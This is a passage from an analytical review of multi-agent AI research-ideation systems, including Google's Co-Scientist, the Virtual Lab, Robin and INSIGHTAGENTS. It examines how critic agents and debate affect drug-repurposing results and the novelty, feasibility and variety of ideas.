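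Evolution also uses extra model calls, and using those calls for fresh attempts might have raised precision as much. An agent that repairs an answer after reading a review also differs from several agents arguing about it. None of these three comparisons tests the system without debate, so their gains should be attributed to search, feedback and rewriting.

### Leukaemia drugs

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of models grading models, because how well a proposal is written doesn't affect the results. Google and its collaborators began with acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. They asked Co-Scientist to find drugs developed for other purposes that might treat it.

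Experts chose five drugs from the suggestions to test on leukaemia cells. Three were active against the cells, including binimetinib, which doctors already use to treat melanoma. The team also tested three candidates with less previous evidence for this disease, and one of them, a compound called KIRA6, was active.

Three of the five drugs were active, but five is a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15% and 95%. It is also unclear what rate to compare this with. Many cancer drugs harm cancer cells in a dish, so a haematologist picking five promising drugs without Co-Scientist might also have found three active ones.

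The experts' role makes it even harder to attribute the results to the tournament. If a system suggests thirty drugs and a specialist picks the five most plausible, the results depend on the specialist's judgement as well as on the system. The experts could have separated the two effects by choosing five drugs from Co-Scientist's ranked list and five from an unranked list by the same model, then testing all ten without knowing which list each came from.

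The results are also far from a treatment. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that they came from cell lines and that the drugs would need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) observes that Google presented only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses, of the form "this drug will work for that". A critic has relatively little to examine in such a hypothesis. It can check for earlier trials, known side effects and a plausible mechanism, but there is no long argument to review.

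### Liver fibrosis

The liver study compared Co-Scientist with a human scientist and involved less steering. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes might contribute to liver fibrosis, the scarring that builds up after long-term damage. Epigenomic changes are chemical and structural changes that affect which genes a cell uses without altering the DNA sequence. Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who led the work, told Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that the team used the response to a single, carefully prepared prompt.

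Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, Peltz read the literature and picked two others, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. The team tested all five on tiny three-dimensional cultures of human liver cells, using the protein TGFβ to trigger scarring. Drugs that blocked HDACs or BRD4 reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 drug was toxic and did not reduce the scarring, and neither of Peltz's choices worked.

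Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes this as two successes among three drugs chosen by Co-Scientist. Co-Scientist actually chose three targets, and the team tested five drugs against them. Four of the five worked, but two out of three is still the fairer count because three of the drugs block BRD4 and so test the same suggestion.

Chance could easily explain why two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did. If exactly two of the five targets work and both Co-Scientist and Peltz picked at random, both working targets would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Peltz is also only one scientist, and he chose targets with a lot of published support. Another specialist, or Peltz on another day, might have chosen better ones.

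Critics have also questioned whether the ideas were new. After Google announced the early results, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics objected in *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* that the drugs were already known to reduce fibrosis. Peltz later told Dolan that he had found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which seven mentioned vorinostat, the HDAC drug in the study, and only two had directly studied its effect on the disease.

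Both of them have a point. Vorinostat was not a new idea for liver fibrosis, but hardly anyone had followed it up, and a system that finds neglected leads among 180,000 papers is useful. The study is therefore better evidence that the system can find and select ideas than that it can invent them.

The 91% reduction reported for vorinostat was in the changes that TGFβ caused in the cells' chromatin (the packaging around DNA), not in scarring. The researchers also added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether the drugs could prevent scarring, while most patients already have scars by the time they see a doctor. Peltz told Dolan that the laboratory was collecting data on established fibrosis.

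### The gene-transfer test

José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, tried Co-Scientist on a question they had already answered in unpublished work. Costa had first asked it how bacteria begin to pass DNA directly to one another, a process called conjugation. The hypotheses looked good, but testing the best one would take months. Penadés realised that they could judge Co-Scientist's answer much sooner if they already knew the result.

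The discovery concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can infect, often only one species or a few strains. Bacterial genomes contain stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which make their own capsids but have to take tails from phages. The team had found identical cf-PICIs in several bacterial species, which was puzzling because a phage tail often works on only one.

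The team's answer was that cf-PICIs leave the burst cell as capsids without tails. Outside, they can attach to loose tails from different phages, and the tail they pick up determines which species they enter next.

Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses. The top-ranked one matched the experimental result that cf-PICIs use tails from diverse phages to reach more hosts, according to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025). In the podcast episode *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* (The Cognitive Revolution), Penadés said the system had also recommended looking at the connector and the adapter, the two proteins that join the capsid to the tail. The laboratory already knew from its genetic experiments that these proteins were important.

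A leak is an unlikely explanation. Costa said on the podcast that the team kept the work secret because it wanted to file a patent. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that Penadés asked Google by email whether it had access to the unpublished research, and the company said it did not.

The more serious objection is that the published literature already contained most of the answer. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Penadés's own group, had reported that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take only tails from phages. The researchers gave Co-Scientist this paper. A reader who knows that cf-PICIs take tails, that tails determine the host and that identical cf-PICIs live in many hosts could easily suggest that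 they take many kinds of tail.

Penadés largely accepts this. He said on the podcast that the problem was perfect for testing the system because all the pieces were available, which was lucky for both sides. But he replies that the step was short only in hindsight. Phage biologists assumed that whatever left an infected cell was a complete particle with its tail already attached. His group had a *Klebsiella* strain that produced plenty of packed capsids but never passed the DNA on, and for years they thought the receiving bacteria must lack the right receptor.

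The answer came from experiments in *E. coli*, in which a student was deleting the phages in the bacterium's genome one at a time. One deletion stopped the transfer even though the cf-PICI remained active. This suggested that one phage could activate the cf-PICI while another supplied the tails. Biologists had known for decades how to make infectious particles by mixing phage capsids with separate tails in a test tube, as Penadés also recalled, but nobody had connected this with how cf-PICIs spread.

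The objection weakens the claim but doesn't refute it. Co-Scientist made a connection that specialists with the same facts had missed, though it didn't work out the answer from nothing. The researchers also gave the question to other AI systems, and none of them produced the right hypothesis, which makes it harder to argue that the prompt gave the answer away.

The test used only one question, chosen by people who knew the answer and could recognise a partial match. The comparison with other systems also cannot show what caused the difference, because Co-Scientist had more computation, its own way of searching the literature, several kinds of review and a tournament. Neither this test nor the drug studies included a version of Co-Scientist without debate. The researchers could have asked the question fifty times with debate and fifty times without it, on the same computing budget, and counted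 how often the right hypothesis ranked first.

The match was also incomplete, because Co-Scientist proposed that the capsids could interact with different tails but did not explain how or where they would meet. The hypothesis made no sense if every particle left the cell complete, so Penadés asked a follow-up question about this problem. He said the reply "was crap". A good reviewer should have raised the problem before a scientist saw the hypothesis.

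However, a reviewer that took the literature more seriously might have rejected the correct hypothesis because it conflicted with what experts believed. When the 2023 paper appeared, the team believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but this later turned out to be wrong. Co-Scientist may have found the right answer partly because it overlooked this belief.

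## How do other systems assign the critic's role, and does the choice matter?

Co-Scientist's Reflection agent can discard a hypothesis before it competes with others. Critics in most other research-ideation systems have less power. They may advise an agent that can ignore the advice, or choose between two finished ideas without changing either.

### A critic in every meeting

The Virtual Lab organises its agents like a university research group. Kyle Swanson, James Zou, John Pak and colleagues published it in *Nature* in July 2025. According to Stanford University (2025), a human scientist sets a problem, and an agent called the Principal Investigator (PI) decides what other expertise the project needs and creates agents to supply it. In the team's main project, the agents designed nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) to bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

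Meetings can include a Scientific Critic, and Freethink's *Inside the “Virtual Lab” where AIs and humans collaborate* reproduces its prompt. The researchers told the Critic to make sure that projects are "rigorous, detailed, feasible, and scientifically sound", to find and correct all errors, and to demand answers that are "maximally complete and detailed but simple and not overly complex". They did not mention novelty. A critic following these instructions would ask for better controls in the bee experiment described earlier, but it would have no particular reason to check whether somebody had already done it.

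The tutorial *The Virtual Lab* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes team meetings and individual meetings. In a team meeting, the PI opens with thoughts and questions, each specialist responds, and the Critic comments on the responses. The PI then starts the next round with follow-up questions. After about three rounds, the PI writes a summary and a recommendation, so the Critic can advise but cannot block a decision. In an individual meeting, one specialist answers, the Critic comments, and the specialist revises. The Critic also reviews the PI's choice of team before the work starts.

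Zou told Farley (2025) that the Critic was "quite essential" and reduced hallucinations. Zou had watched many meetings, so this impression deserves some weight, but running the same meetings with and without the Critic would be much better evidence. Two of the team's 92 nanobodies showed promising binding to recent variants, but this result reflects the specialists, the design software and the human scientists as well as the Critic.

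This design did not stop the agents from recommending AlphaFold-Multimer, an older program for predicting protein structures. They did so because they ran on GPT-4o, whose training data ended before the release of AlphaFold 3. The Critic ran on the same model, so an instruction to correct all errors could not have helped it notice that a newer program existed, although a web search could have. In another case, the agents kept suggesting that the team try both antibodies and nanobodies, and a human had to rewrite the meeting's prompt to make them choose.

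### A judge that only ranks

Robin comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, and appeared in *Nature* on the same day as Co-Scientist, according to Nature Asia. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) used the system to look for existing drugs that might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed testing whether drugs could help certain cells at the back of the eye engulf debris, and suggested 30 candidates.

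A literature agent called Falcon then wrote a report on each drug, covering the reasons it might work and its possible limitations. An LLM judge compared these reports two at a time and picked a winner based on the scientific rationale, the drug's pharmacology and the quality of the supporting studies. Falcon therefore does most of the criticism in Robin, while the judge decides how much that criticism matters but doesn't rewrite anything.

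This suits a list of drugs, because a suggestion to try a particular compound leaves little to revise. It would suit the bee hypothesis less well, because that proposal had a serious but fixable fault. A judge that only ranks might have put it near the bottom of the list, when a critic's feedback could have led to a fix.

Robin compares every possible pair when there are 25 candidates or fewer, which means at most 300 comparisons. For longer lists it draws 300 pairs at random, so each of 30 drugs has 20 matches on average. It then fits a Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each candidate a strength *s* and assumes that

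P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A drug with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of matches. The method fits the strengths to all the results together, so the order of the matches doesn't affect them, whereas it can affect an Elo rating.

FutureHouse took unusual care over the judge in its Robin system. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the hypotheses and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them. Using models from different companies reduces the risk of a model favouring its own output. Domain experts also compared pairs of hypotheses, and Ghareeb and colleagues had a third model turn those choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as random selection would give. Some of that agreement came from the instructions, which were based on the experts' choices.

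The judge was also more consistent than the experts. When given the same pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts and 50% for a coin toss. If an expert has a real preference but follows it only some of the time, a 61% repeat rate implies following it in about 73% of comparisons, so the experts were a rather noisy standard to match. However, consistency doesn't show that the judge chose well, because a judge that always chose the longer report would score 100%.

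The team tested the five drugs at the top of the first ranking and followed up one of them, Y-27632. It used the results to ask Robin for more candidates, which led to ripasudil, an approved glaucoma drug that worked better in the same test. Robin's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase in engulfed material, while a human analysis of the data found a 1.75-fold increase. The experiments support the idea of using this class of drug, but they can't show how much the judge contributed without tests of some low-ranked drugs.

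### Experts made from papers

*Distill, Debate, Discover* gives each debating agent background on a line of research as well as a job title. Its system, INSIGHTAGENTS, starts with one paper on the topic and repeatedly follows a search engine's recommendations to related work. A model sorts the papers by type of research and selects three lines of work. For each, it writes an "insight" describing how researchers have changed their methods, what they assume and which problems they have not resolved. Each expert agent's prompt includes one insight, the findings behind it and the abstracts of the relevant papers.

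One debate concerned how a chatbot should use its memories of a person. An expert on adapting to users' preferences proposed an "influence budget" that would limit the effect of uncertain memories on a reply. An expert on memory systems objected that limiting only uncertain memories was not enough, because the chatbot might be confident about a preference the person had since abandoned. The next draft considered whether a memory was current, but left the budget vague. A third expert, in memory evaluation, then suggested four specific levels of influence that an experiment could compare.

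Another expert, not the system's official critic, raised the objection about abandoned preferences. That critic has no insight of its own. It receives the current draft and a summary of the latest discussion, but not the full debate, because the designers wanted an independent reviewer rather than another participant in a premature consensus. The agents can't easily talk such a critic out of an objection, but it might waste a round raising a point the experts have already answered. The Virtual Lab's Critic, by contrast, reads the conversation so far.

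### Skeptics, methodologists and mentors

*AutoResearchClaw* has a Skeptic and a Methodologist, but they join after the experiments. The Skeptic questions whether the results are statistically significant and looks for confounding factors. The Methodologist checks whether other researchers could reproduce the work and whether test data leaked into training. An Optimist highlights the strong findings, and another agent combines the three views into a list of supported and unsupported claims.

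*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) has five specialised skeptics, which look for limitations that a scientific paper fails to admit. The Methodology Skeptic's prompt tells it to look for "holes in the experimental setup that bias the comparison". It then lists what to check:

- whether the authors tuned the competing methods as carefully as their own;
- whether they left out an obvious method to compare against;
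- whether their measure of success favours their method by construction;
- whether any test data were already in the training data;
- whether an ablation added parts when it should have removed them;
- whether they used one dataset where other researchers normally use several.

A Scope Skeptic instead looks for claims broader than the tests behind them, such as a claim about all languages based only on experiments in English.

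These prompts are much more useful than an instruction to be critical, because each item tells the model what to check. They are also specific to one field. A machine-learning researcher would recognise every item on the Methodology Skeptic's list, but none of them would lead a critic to ask whether bees near farms eat a poorer mix of pollen. A system for biologists would need a different list, and with any list, a proposal could pass despite a fault that the list doesn't cover.

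A critic's role description can also be misleading. *Debate as Reward* describes its Critic as "a methodological evaluator", but the Critic's main task is to decide whether a generated idea uses the same core method as a given abstract. The prompt tells it to ignore datasets and evaluation, where many methodological faults occur. An excellent idea that uses a different method could do badly.

Other systems differ in what the critic may do. In *MotivGraph-SoIQ* (2025), a mentor agent asks questions about innovation, feasibility and rationality, such as which tools would implement the idea. It may not search for information, suggest an answer or edit the proposal, so the researcher agent has to find its own solution. In *URSA* (2025), by contrast, a critic lists an idea's flaws, a "competitor" then proposes a way to counter the hypothesis, and the original agent revises its work in response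 to both.

*FIG-MAC* (2026) divides review among technical, practical and ethical reviewers. *Deep Ideation* (2025) instead fine-tunes its critic on simulations of how a peer reviewer might reason.

| System | Who criticises | What the critic receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab | Scientific Critic | The conversation and the latest answers | Advise |
| Robin | Falcon, then an LLM judge | Literature for Falcon; two finished reports for the judge | Rank |
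| INSIGHTAGENTS | Three experts and a critic | Papers for the experts; the draft and a summary for the critic | Advise |
| *MotivGraph-SoIQ* | Mentor | The idea and the reasons for it | Ask questions |
| *URSA* | Critic and competitor | The hypothesis; the competitor also gets the critique | Advise and propose an alternative |

None of these critics has a formal veto, but a low ranking can have the same effect. Ghareeb and colleagues tested only the top five of Robin's first 30 candidates. Unlike a reviewer with a veto, which must at least find something wrong with an idea, a ranking judge can eliminate an idea just by ranking others above it.

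### Does real expertise beat a job title?

On 100 topics in language-model research and related fields, two LLM judges gave INSIGHTAGENTS a higher average rating than three other ideation systems. Two human researchers who ranked proposals on ten of the topics also put it first on average. However, the judges preferred another system, AI Scientist-v2, on feasibility, often because INSIGHTAGENTS proposed large studies that needed human annotators. These comparisons are between entire systems, so they cannot show whether the experts' knowledge made the difference.

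The ablations in *Distill, Debate, Discover* come closer. The researchers changed one part of the system at a time, and an LLM judge compared each altered version with the full system on 30 topics. A score of 50 means the two versions did equally well, and a lower score means the change made the system worse.

| Change | Novelty | Feasibility | Expected effectiveness | Average of five qualities |
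|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts get paper titles and abstracts but no insights | 41.7 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 47.3 |
| The model writes the insights from memory | 43.3 | 51.7 | 50.8 | 49.5 |
| One agent drafts, reviews and revises in a single response | 19.2 | 51.7 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

Removing the insights made little difference overall. Novelty fell to 41.7, but with only 30 topics, two equally good versions could easily produce a score like that by chance. The experts also kept their papers, so this ablation tests whether a model benefits from a written synthesis of the literature when it can already read the abstracts.

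Letting the model write its insights from memory made even less difference, at 49.5. This is the study's closest comparison of real expertise with a job title, but three paragraphs of remembered research still give an agent much more information about its role than the prompt "You are an expert in dialogue systems". None of the versions had such a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether literature-based experts are better than plain role labels.

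The researchers suspect that the judge was biased against the full system. Proposals written from memory cited an average of 1.9 works, typically from around 2021, while the full system's proposals cited 3.6, typically from 2026. The judge was familiar with the older work, which made those proposals easier for it to follow. If this explanation is right, reading new papers may have a real benefit that an LLM judge can't easily detect. Human experts who know the recent literature could measure it better.

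Removing the debate hurt the results far more than removing the insights did. But the single agent that replaced the debate had to do everything in one response, followed by the same final rewrite, so removing the debate also removed most of the computation.

### Leaders, professors and students

In *Beyond Brainstorming*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested job titles more directly. They had three agents discuss a machine-learning topic for four rounds before one of them wrote a proposal. All the agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V3, and could search the literature. The researchers varied the agents' disciplines and seniority, appointed a leader in one version, and compared these groups with a single agent that reflected on its own work.

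Each arrangement produced 1,000 proposals, and two other models, Qwen3-32B and o1-mini, scored them out of 10. The overall scores were:

| Who wrote the proposal | Qwen3-32B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.75 | 7.52 |
| Three agents, no leader | 8.21 | 7.96 |
| Three agents with a leader | 8.32 | 7.98 |
| Three agents from different disciplines | 8.52 | 8.09 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior agents | 8.48 | 8.09 |
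| Early-career agents only | 7.73 | 7.56 |

Adding a leader to the group raised scores very little, by 0.11 when Qwen3-32B judged the work and by 0.02 when o1-mini did. Chen and colleagues conclude that a leader substantially improves the work, but the gains they report for the leader-led group, 0.57 and 0.46, are relative to one agent working alone. The group without a leader achieved most of that improvement.

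Mixing disciplines or levels of seniority helped more. Groups with different disciplines scored 0.31 higher than the plain group of three according to one judge and 0.13 higher according to the other. The gain over a single agent was largest for "integration depth", a measure of how well a proposal combines different perspectives. A team of different specialists would be expected to do well on that measure, but novelty also rose, by about a point under Qwen3-32B, so the benefit was not limited to a measure designed around collaboration.

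The most striking result is that the early-career group did no better than a single agent. The researchers conclude that expertise is essential, but every agent was the same model with the same knowledge and search tool. The junior agents were only instructed to act like people who knew less. A better interpretation is that a model plays the part it is given, and may leave out good ideas that don't fit the part. A designer who calls a critic a student to make it modest could lose good ideas as a result.

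The early-career group's proposals were the least novel, but o1-mini gave them the highest score for workability (7.83, compared with 7.54 for the mixed-discipline group). This may reflect the usual trade-off between novelty and feasibility. More discussion had the opposite effect. When Chen and colleagues extended discussions from five rounds to twelve, o1-mini's novelty score rose from 7.90 to 8.27 and its workability score fell from 7.70 to 7.59. Adding a fourth or fifth agent had almost no effect.

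Human reviewers have confirmed only part of this. In a blind test of 40 pairs, they preferred the group's proposal to the single agent's in 87.5% of comparisons, which is strong evidence that the discussion produced something they liked. To compare leaders, disciplines and levels of seniority, Chen and colleagues relied instead on the two judges, whose scores differed from human scores by just under half a point on average. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out over 1,000 proposals, but a bias toward ambitious, wide-ranging plans would not, and it could account for much of the difference between a team of professors and a team of students.

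The agents in the experiment were also supposed to cooperate, and none had the job of refuting the others. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which agents to include in a discussion than about which to appoint as critic.

### A critic from another company

Two copies of a model given different roles still learned from the same data. A different model might notice different faults, as two human reviewers often do. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) cites research in which two people reviewing the same paper usually had no criticism in common. It also compares reviews submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviews that a detector flagged as LLM-written shared more criticisms with each other than unflagged reviews of the same paper did. The gap was 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. These differences are small, but they suggest that a second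 LLM review adds less than a second human review.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether using a different model as the reviewer helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in either the original conversation or a new one, and GPT-5.4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 also reviewed them. Song scored the reviewers with F1, which combines the share of planted errors each found with the share of its complaints that were correct.

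Hiding the original conversation from Claude barely changed its F1, which was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. INSIGHTAGENTS hid the debate from its critic to keep the critic independent, but this result suggests that the precaution may not achieve much by itself.

GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than Claude in a new conversation, but it found partly different errors. Both models found 41% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with an overlap of 52% between two separate Claude reviews. One review by each model therefore caught 57% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews caught 43%.

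The mixed pair did not catch significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the result is not clear evidence for mixing models. GPT-5.4 may just have been good at reviewing this material. If so, a designer should choose the best available critic, regardless of which model wrote the work. Coming from a different company than the author, Claude, evidently did not make up for Gemini 2.5 Flash's weaker ability as a reviewer. It scored lowest of the reviewers, and below Claude's review of its own work in the original conversation.

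Models from different companies may also be less independent than they appear. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. If this holds for research ideas, the models most worth using as critics are also the most likely to share the mistakes of the model that proposed the idea.

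Song's finding may not hold for research ideas, because finding a planted error in a tutorial is different from judging a hypothesis. Robin uses models from different companies as author and judge, but Ghareeb and colleagues did not report how a judge from the author's company would have ranked the same drugs. Researchers could adapt Song's method by planting faults in research proposals, such as a missing control or an experiment that somebody has already published. They could then give the proposals to critics that use the same model as the author and to critics that use different ones, with and without a search engine. I suspect search would matter more than the choice of model, at least for spotting published experiments.

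### What happens when people are told to disagree

Organisations appointed critics long before AI systems did. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a plan, whether or not they agree with it. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of experiments on this practice. In a typical experiment, some people received an expert's recommendation on a planning problem, and others also received a critique of it. A third method, dialectical inquiry, paired the recommendation with a complete counterplan based on opposing assumptions. The researchers then measured how good the participants' decisions or predictions were.

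Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert's recommendation alone. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker, and neither method was clearly better than the other. By analogy, these findings support adding a critic to an ideation system, but give less reason to expect much from an additional agent that argues for a rival plan, like the competitor in *URSA*.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared people who faced a sincere dissenter with people who faced someone playing devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the others knew about that person's real opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think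 of more arguments for what they already believed.

These findings are compatible because Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth and colleagues compared it with genuine dissent. An agent told to disagree might therefore be better than no critic but a poor substitute for one that has reached a different conclusion.

A system can produce something like sincere dissent by letting agents work separately before they meet. In the gem problem described earlier, one agent disagreed with another because it had calculated a different number, without being told to object. The memory expert in INSIGHTAGENTS also had a reason to disagree, which came from a different set of papers. An agent told only to find faults will probably find some in any proposal, and the agent revising the proposal has to work out which ones matter.

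The analogy is weakest on sincerity. A person who stands alone against a group shows conviction, and the others may think harder to understand why. An agent revising a proposal receives only text, so it could not tell an assigned critic's objection from an identical one by an independent critic unless the prompt named the speaker. Liang and colleagues' debaters opposed each other on instruction and still did better on trick questions than a model reflecting alone, so for questions with a definite answer, an objection can be useful even if nobody believes it.

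Researchers could test whether the human findings about sincerity apply to agents with a simple experiment. They could give a reviser the same objections to a hypothesis, presented either as the work of a critic instructed to object or as the opinion of an expert who had rejected the hypothesis. If the revisions were equally good, the human findings would have little relevance to debates between agents.

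Those findings may be more relevant to the scientist who reads the final proposal. The people in Schwenk's experiments read a recommendation with a written critique beside it, much like a scientist who receives an INSIGHTAGENTS proposal with its list of limitations. A system that settles every objection internally and delivers only a polished proposal leaves out the critique, which is what helped people decide in those experiments.

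## Do critics and debate make ideas more novel, feasible or varied?

An assigned critic helped people make better decisions in the experiments that Schwenk combined, and many AI researchers assume that critics help language models in a similar way. Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, start from the premise that structured dialogues between models can improve the novelty and feasibility of ideas. In their survey, Shahhosseini and colleagues go further and credit debate and critique with promoting "out-of-the-box problem solving", which they count among the hallmarks of transformational creativity, the kind that changes a field's assumptions. They add that such labels describe expected tendencies, and that transformational creativity is still elusive.

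In experiments, discussion among agents usually leads judges to see the ideas as more novel but has little effect on feasibility. It also tends to make separate runs of a system produce more similar ideas.

### From no critic to four rounds of criticism

Ueda and colleagues varied the amount of criticism and kept the rest of the process the same. They used seven topics from Si and colleagues, such as reducing social bias in language models and improving the code they write. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, read ten related papers and wrote five ideas at a time.

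The simplest version involved no critique or revision. In the baseline, the same model criticised its five ideas and then revised them. Other versions repeated this cycle up to four times, or collected up to four critiques before a single revision. Two more gave either the critic or the writer expertise in another field, such as physics or finance. The team ran each of the ten versions 20 times per topic, producing 7,000 ideas.

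To measure variety, they turned each idea into a vector and treated two ideas as duplicates if their cosine similarity was above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. To measure quality, they had GPT-4 judge a tournament between the baseline's proposals and those of each alternative version, then calculated the share of top-ranked proposals that came from the alternative. A share of 0.5 means the change made no difference.

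| Version | Share of ideas that were not duplicates | Share of the top 10 | Share of the top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criticism | 0.69 | Not reported | Not reported |
| One round of self-criticism (baseline) | 0.77 | Reference | Reference |
| Two rounds | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Three rounds | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Four rounds | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Two critics | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Three critics | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
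| Four critics | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Critic from another field | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Writer from another field | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Criticism made the ideas less repetitive, and extra rounds helped more than extra critics, but quality hardly changed. The best version, which used a critic from another field, scored 0.55, meaning it took 38 or 39 of the 70 top-ten places across the seven topics. If all eight alternatives were as good as the baseline, the best would typically score about 0.58 and the worst about 0.42 by chance, which is close to the actual results.

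Ueda and colleagues conclude that three critics and two or three rounds of revision work best together, but none of their ten versions had both. In their data, GPT-4 had no clear preference for more criticism over one round of it. They report no tournament result for ideas that received no criticism, so their data don't show whether GPT-4 would prefer one round to none.

Their abstract also states that more diverse critics make proposals more feasible. But GPT-4 only picked the better idea overall and never scored feasibility. Some improvement in feasibility is plausible, because the critic's instructions were mostly about practicalities. They told the critic to report missing details, such as datasets, metrics, prompts and test cases, as well as any plan to involve human participants and anything a student could not finish within two months. The revision instructions did ask for more novel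 ideas, but this kind of criticism gives the reviser little help with novelty.

The critic's instructions may also explain the drop in duplicates, because two proposals for similar methods look less alike once each names its own dataset, metric and example prompts. Ueda and colleagues could read some pairs of similar ideas before and after revision to see whether the ideas had changed or only gained detail.

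They did not match the amount of computation either. If each step takes one model call, generating ideas without criticism takes one call, the baseline takes three and the four-round version takes nine. Nine calls without criticism would have produced 45 ideas instead of five, although many would have been repeats.

### Simulated colleagues

Much of the early case for reviewing agents came from two 2024 systems. *ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024) starts from one influential paper and adds related papers and concepts that often appear alongside them. It then writes a research problem, a method and an experiment, and revises each part after several reviewing agents comment on it.

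Baek and colleagues derived the reviewers' criteria from real researchers' judgements so that the feedback would reflect what scientists value. Human and LLM judges rated the resulting ideas above those of simpler systems, including on novelty, and the team attributes part of the improvement to repeated revision. Ueda and colleagues' flat tournament results give reason to doubt that many rounds are necessary, at least when the critic mainly requests details.

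The other system, VirSci, simulates research teams. Su, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, modelled each agent on a real scientist's publication record and hid the scientist's name. A leader invites collaborators, the team agrees on a topic, and the members take turns refining an existing idea or proposing a new one. Each member then compares the three leading ideas with related papers and votes for the most novel. The agents vote without seeing the earlier discussion.

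Su and colleagues compared VirSci with AI Scientist, which refines ideas with a single agent, and with HypoGen, another multi-agent system. Ten PhD students in computer science rated the abstracts without knowing which system had produced them. When all three systems ran on GPT-4o, VirSci scored 5.24 out of 10 for novelty and 4.52 for feasibility, while AI Scientist scored 4.94 and 4.18.

The team also tried to keep computation similar by comparing four agents and five turns of discussion with AI Scientist's 50 turns of self-reflection. The result is stronger than most in this field because novelty and feasibility both rose without a large increase in computation.

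However, the comparison covered only one topic, a small language model called NanoGPT, and the systems differ in many ways besides debate. HypoGen also uses several agents, yet the students rated its abstracts slightly less novel than AI Scientist's (4.78). Using several agents was evidently not enough by itself to raise novelty ratings.

One of VirSci's ablations suggests that part of the benefit of discussion may depend on access to past papers. Su and colleagues created an overall novelty score, which is high when an abstract is far from past papers, close to later ones, and similar to later papers with many citations. On 200 abstracts, this score had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings of novelty. In a dataset covering many fields, teams scored 4.65 when they could consult past papers both while writing ideas and while assessing them, and no more than 3.99 when they lacked the papers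 in one or both steps.

### An agent that can choose to debate

ResearchAgent and VirSci hold their reviews and discussions on a schedule. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, a trained agent decides whether to hold a debate. It receives the title of a research grant and may take up to five actions. At each step it can search for papers, simulate a debate, write, stop, or use "spark", which reverses an assumption behind the proposal. Training rewards final proposals that depart from earlier work but remain feasible and relevant.

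The researchers used a test set of 491 grants from the US National Science Foundation. For each grant, GPT-5.1 reconstructed a plausible original proposal from the project's records and later papers, and judged whether the agent's proposal was more original than the reconstruction. The 8-billion-parameter version of the agent won 56.3% of these comparisons, while a version trained only to search and write won 33.3%.

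The 23-point difference is large, but the researchers removed debate and spark together, so nobody can tell how much of it came from debate. They included feasibility in the reward but reported no results for it.

The team charted the actions of one version of the agent, which also received rewards for its intermediate steps. It used spark often and debate relatively rarely. The researchers suspect that debate took up too many of the agent's five actions, because the agent first has to choose participants and find evidence for them. An agent allowed more actions might debate more.

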